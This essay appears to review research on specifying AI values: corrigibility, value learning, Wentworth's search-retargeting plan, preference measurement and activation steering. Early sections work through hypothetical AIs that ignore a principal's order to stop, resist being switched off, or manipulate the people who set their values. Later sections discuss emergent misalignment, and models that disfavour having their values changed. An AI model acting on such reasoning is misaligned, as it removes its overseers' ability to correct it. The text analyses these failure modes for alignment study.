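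Suppose an AI gardener is deciding whether to dig up an old flower bed. It thinks there is a 0.9 chance that digging is worth +10 to the owner and a 0.1 chance that it is worth −50, because her dog may be buried there. Digging without asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. If the AI asks first and the owner knows the answer, it will dig only when she would be glad of it, so the expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The AI therefore asks, and doesn't dig if she says no.

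The AI defers to her only because she knows something it doesn't. If she gives the right answer with probability *q*, asking and obeying is worth 14*q* − 5. At *q* = 0.6 this is 3.4, which is less than 4, so the AI digs without asking.

Now suppose the AI has studied the owner for years and has already taken into account everything her answer could reveal. It still thinks there is a 0.9 chance that digging is good for her. When she tells it to stop, it learns nothing from her order. Digging is still worth 4 and stopping is worth 0, so it digs. An AI that foresees this may resist being switched off earlier, so that it can finish learning and then act.

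*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents this objection as a response to CHAI from MIRI, the organisation of the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In its summary, an AI says it will fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, but it is certain about making paperclips. Uncertainty makes an AI cautious only about the possibilities its designers gave it.

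Some people see no problem here, because the owner would only lose by stopping an AI that has learned her values as well as anyone can. This is a good answer if the AI's estimates are right. But if the real chance that the dog is buried there is 0.3, digging is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−50) = −8, while the AI still calculates 4. Whether its estimates are right depends on the rule it uses to infer values from human behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that somebody has to supply part of that rule.

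It also doesn't help to keep the AI permanently unsure by making it believe that people's answers are uninformative. If it thinks the owner's answers are no better than a coin flip, *q* is 0.5 and asking is worth 2, so it has no reason to ask.

Other designs give an AI a motive to manipulate the people who choose its next values. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, described this motive in agents that will adopt new values from people but act on their current ones until then. He also described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. An AI that treats people's answers as evidence about a fixed target has less of this motive, since it learns nothing about the target from an answer it has rigged.

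If an AI holds values as probabilities, its developers therefore still have to specify a rule for learning values, though not the values themselves. That is still progress, because the rule is probably much shorter than a list of everything people care about.

### Choosing what to aim at

Many researchers leave this rule unstated. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on value alignment and found that most don't define values and use preferences as a stand-in. But someone's preference for one answer over another is behaviour, like the chess player's moves, and treating it as a value assumes a great deal about how she chooses. The review covers what researchers wrote, so it doesn't show that their systems behave worse.

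Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that aiming an AI at any formal statement of values can't produce alignment that lasts as the AI becomes more capable and meets new situations. One reason is David Hume's point that facts about what is don't by themselves establish what ought to be. A person may pick answer A over answer B out of deep conviction, on a whim, or because she misread B, and the record of her choice is the same. Even a perfect account of what she wants wouldn't show that an AI should give it to her. He adds, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no single utility function can represent them all.

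These arguments are strong against a target like "whatever is truly good" but weaker against "help this woman with her garden", because the people who chose the second target have already decided that helping her is right. But another of Spizzirri's arguments applies to modest targets too. An AI that must get its user's consent may learn that trusting users are easier to help, and may build her trust until she approves things she would once have refused. It would still have her consent, but not in the sense its designers intended.

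*How to specify an alignment target* divides choosing a target into coming up with an idea, writing a detailed specification, and encoding that specification in a form that can train an AI. "Human values" is only an idea. The AI company Anthropic trained an early assistant to be helpful and harmless without writing a detailed specification. Crowd workers ranked the assistant's answers, and those rankings largely determined what the two words meant in practice. A good description of what people value would help with the specification, but someone would still have to encode it.

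The post also distinguishes targets by who can change them later. People could set an AI's values permanently, or they could tell it once to value whatever people value and let it work out the rest. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal of the second kind. The AI would do roughly what people would want if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast, and understood themselves perfectly. Such a target depends heavily on the learning rule, because people may be unable to correct it later.

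Alternatively, people could keep the power to change the AI's values at any time, even when it is convinced they are wrong. They could then accept a mediocre description, since the owner could stop the gardener before it reached the dog. But a fully updated AI wouldn't stop, so developers who choose this target have to know how to make an AI accept correction from people it thinks are mistaken.

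## Setting an AI's values: what finding them inside the system allows

Developers could set an AI's aims by finding whatever holds them inside the system and rewriting it, as someone might swap the scores in the tea drinker's table. Or they could train the system until it behaves as they want, without finding what holds its aims.

### Retargeting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposed a way to rewrite an AI system's aims. He had noticed that many complicated plans for aligning AI assumed excellent interpretability tools, which show what goes on inside trained AI systems. He argued that anyone with such tools could use a simpler method, which he called "Just Retarget the Search". They would find the AI's internal concept of what they want it to pursue, find the internal process that searches for ways to reach goals, and direct that process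 at the concept.

The plan assumes that the AI has learned a usable concept of the target, such as what its user intends. It also assumes that training produces a general-purpose search, which can take many different goals as input and look for ways to achieve each one, much as a satnav can plan a route to any address.

If both assumptions hold, they supply much of what Benson-Tilsen says is missing. The place where the search takes in its goal would be a telopheme, and the search and the knowledge it uses would be the telophore that turns the goal into effects. The AI's own concept would give the specifier a way to say what they want. Wentworth expects the specifier to compose a target from the AI's concepts, and guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express than "human values".

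The assumptions don't guarantee that the new target will last. Wentworth writes that the AI should be competent enough to handle changes in its concepts, or the target may lose its meaning. But competence may not be enough, since the giraffe trust could hire excellent zoologists and still not know which of four species its founder meant. Wentworth also thinks developers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, so that a half-trained system doesn't pursue something else. He wouldn't want to try the plan on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He claims the plan would remove the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal its developers chose, but they would still have to choose the goal.

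In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one reader doubted that search explains most of what a capable system does. No computer can compare 10^100 plans. A system might compare ten, or a million, so its behaviour depends largely on how it comes up with those plans. Suppose the tea drinker only thinks of actions that involve the kettle and the tea shelf. If someone swaps its scores for tea and coffee, it will try to get coffee but still consider only those actions.

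Wentworth replied that there are general methods for drawing up such lists. In a maze, for example, you can ignore the walls and prefer turns that reduce your straight-line distance to the exit. This works for any start and any exit, so it would still be useful if the goal changed.

Another commenter brought up Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with rules of thumb for judging whether a move helps to win. If someone told it to collect as many pawns as possible, it could still search, but its rules of thumb would still judge moves by whether they help to win, and someone would have to recompute its endgame tables. A retargeted AI might therefore lose out to AIs whose skills fit their original goals. A third commenter thought retargeted AIs would serve human values inefficiently but well enough, provided people retargeted all the AIs that mattered. This dispute is about how capably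 an AI would pursue its new goal, and it resembles Benson-Tilsen's point that a liking for blueberries consists partly of trained hands and eyes.

The first commenter also asked whether someone who fully understood an adult's brain, and could edit it, could easily retarget that person's search. Wentworth said basically yes, though the result would be quite unlike a human. He pointed to a man whose job had required him to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and to ship books abroad by Christmas. But the man presumably shipped the books for some further reason, such as keeping his job, and a new errand wouldn't change that. Wentworth answered that a search often starts smaller searches for parts of its problem, and that only the "outermost call", the search that serves no other search, needs a new target. The commenter accepted that a trained system could be built like this, though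 he still expected search to play a smaller part.

The man's errands show that people have a search that someone can redirect. They don't show that people have an outermost goal, one that sits above all the others, and Benson-Tilsen doubts that people do. If people lack one, a trained AI might too. Wentworth suggests that such an AI might not be very dangerous, but humans have reshaped the Earth, possibly without an outermost goal, which is a reason to doubt this.

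### Describing a language model's values

Most experiments on the values of AI systems use large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) put together 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and made them pick one. They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options, because a model with no preference may pick "A" every time.

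They then looked for scores that would explain the choices. Each outcome *x* gets an average score μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the standard normal curve's rule for turning a distance into a probability. Suppose the fall in poverty has an average score of 1.5, the kayak has 0.3, and both have a variance of 0.72. The distance is 1.2 / 1.2 = 1, so the model should pick the fall in poverty about 84% of the time.

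Such scores fitted larger models better. The largest models had circular preferences, preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples. The scores also revealed preferences that nobody had asked the models to have. The scores for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny such preferences when asked directly.

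The fitted scores are an observer's summary of a model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple formulas that estimate an outcome's score from the model's internal activity. In larger models, these estimates predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted scores did, so the models contain information about what they will choose. But a probe can pick up information that plays no part in the choice, and changing that information would not change what the model chooses.

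Open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, are a better test of whether the scores guide a model's choices. The largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. The scores evidently predict some choices outside the original test, though these are still answers to hypothetical questions.

The researchers also included outcomes in which the model's own preferences would later be reversed. Larger models were less inclined to choose futures with big reversals, which bears on whether a mind will keep its values. As the researchers note, this doesn't show that current models resist being changed. Wanting to keep a value also doesn't guarantee keeping it, since a person who says she would hate to stop loving the sea may still stop loving it after ten years inland.

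*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) described models' values by having models judge one another. Two models answered a question, typically one taken from Reddit, and another decided which answer better fitted a written list of principles, such as one about kindness. The models that answered weren't shown the principles, and the judges weren't told which models had written the answers. The method gives more weight to judges that score well themselves, on the assumption that a kind model is a better judge of kindness. Human judges disagreed with the models about as much as they disagreed with one another.

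The models' descriptions of their own values predicted these scores poorly. Grok 4 gave itself the maximum rating for kindness but ranked sixth of eight, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated itself lowest and ranked third.

Chang and colleagues also gave each of five models five personas by adding an instruction, such as to follow the principles of Taoism. The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the underlying model for 21%. A description of a model's values may therefore be wrong once someone changes its instructions. It also means that people can set a model's measured values with a few lines of text, without knowing anything about its internals, at least while the text stays in the model's context.

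### Setting values through training

Training can produce a similar change without an instruction. Chang and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of examples) to have a loving character. The original model scored 1426 for lovingness, the lowest of the six models compared. The fine-tuned version scored 1573, and the original scored 1579 when its instructions included the loving principles. The 147-point rise from fine-tuning means that the group's combined judgement gave the fine-tuned version about 2.3 times as much weight as the original.

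The result partly answers Benson-Tilsen's question about ontogeny, because nobody had to find lovingness inside the model. Developers can choose some traits, describe them in words and train a model to show them. But the researchers tested the model on the same principles it had learned from, so the result shows that the training taught the model those principles but doesn't show what else it changed.

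Mazeika and colleagues tried to set a model's whole ranking of outcomes. Their target came from a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a larger model played six Americans for each question, with ages, jobs and incomes drawn from census data. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,196 questions to give each answer as often as the assembly did. A second part of the training kept the model's internal activity on ordinary text close to what it had been. On 2,550 other questions, the model agreed with the assembly's majority 90.6% of the time, up from 73.2% before fine-tuning.

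The test questions were new, but they paired outcomes from the same pool of 373. Each outcome had appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the model had many chances to learn where the assembly ranked it. The political leaning of the model's answers also shrank visibly, which suggests that the training affected more than the pairs it used.

The researchers describe their method as reshaping the preferences that produce a model's behaviour, whereas other methods change only the behaviour. Yet they trained the model's choice between "A" and "B". When asked open questions, the model named its highest-scoring option 36.6% of the time before the training and 30.0% afterwards. They take this to mean that the model still largely uses its scores. But the new ranking failed to predict 70% of the model's open answers, which suggests that the preferences it shows in A/B choices don't control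 those answers.

An AI that keeps learning after its developers have set its values may learn things that disturb those values. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied how fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of example can make it behave badly across a broad range of questions, though much more on some than on others. They tried different learning schedules to find a model that learned the narrow lesson equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example.

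However, a model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before the narrow training, could partly predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The training also shifted the model's activity in similar directions on the training examples and on the test questions. Such a prediction is closer to what Benson-Tilsen asks for than a summary of present behaviour is, because it uses the model's internal activity to predict the effects of a change in its history. But it forecasts the effects of one kind of training, and a specifier needs to work backwards from the effects they want to the training that would produce them.

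The stage of training at which a value is found may also matter. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracks directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as "evil" or "sycophantic" (flattering) during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. These directions changed most early in training but never quite settled, and the changes corresponded to different versions of the trait. For instance, sadism became a larger part of "evil" early on. Someone who found the "evil" direction in a half-trained model and relied on it later would have a somewhat outdated idea of what it does. Wentworth's plan to retarget a system repeatedly during training would have to allow for this.

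### Whether finding something shows where to change it

Wentworth's plan also assumes that someone who has found a concept inside an AI knows where to intervene. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar assumption about facts. It used 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly, such as the city where the Space Needle stands.

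To find where the model stored a fact, the researchers scrambled its internal representation of the subject's name until it no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original activity a few layers at a time (a language model processes text in a stack of layers) and noted which layers brought the right answer back. Separately, they edited one layer at a time to make the model give a chosen false answer, and compared the results.

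The edits worked very well, but their success depended little on whether they targeted the layer where a fact seemed to be stored. At the layer editors normally used, edits were slightly less successful for the facts that seemed to be stored there. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and knowing where each fact was stored raised this only to 94.8%. Even when the task was to erase or strengthen a fact, its location explained at most about 3 percentage points more of the variation. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others.

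"Does Localization Inform Editing?" concluded that where a model stores a fact and where to intervene to change it are different questions, which is very close to Benson-Tilsen's distinction. But the result also gives some hope to people who want to specify an AI's values, because researchers could reliably change facts without needing to know where the model stored them. The tests used short English sentences and small, old models, and a value that affects thousands of decisions may be harder to override than a fact such as a tower's location.

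*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well methods find concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models with how well they change the models' use of those concepts. It tested 500 concepts at a time, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. To test finding, it measured how often a method ranked a text that contained the concept above one that didn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To test changing, it used each method to make the model bring the concept into its answers to unrelated requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, with high scores only for answers that included the concept, did what the request asked and read fluently.

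| Method | Finding the concept (0 to 1) | Bringing it into answers (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (best of three kinds) | not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The last three methods look for a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the concept, then steer the model by pushing its activity in that direction. They find concepts equally well but differ greatly in how well they steer. The probe is trained only to distinguish texts with the concept from texts without it, and is almost useless for steering. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues designed, is trained to find the concept and produce it at the same time, and steers more than five times as well. A direction can therefore serve both purposes if researchers select it for both.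 With every method, pushing harder also made the model worse at doing what the request asked.

Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into thousands of separate features, did badly in this comparison, with a steering score of 0.165. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that the labels were wrong, so they relabelled the features by checking which were active in Stack Exchange posts that users had tagged with topics such as baseball. With these labels, steering came close to one common kind of fine-tuning, though it still fell short of instructions in the prompt. The labels worked almost as well when Jørgensen and Hansen skipped checking in advance whether a feature affected the model's output, so in this case a more accurate description of the inside of a model showed people which features to adjust.

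This is the best support for Wentworth among these experiments, but it has limits. Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most the 50 best matches between features and topics for each forum, so a specifier who needs one particular concept may not find a good match. They also describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model. A model steered towards baseball brings up baseball when answering about something else, which is different from acting so that more people play baseball. To retarget a search, someone would have to connect the concept to whatever selects the system's actions, and none of these experiments tried this.
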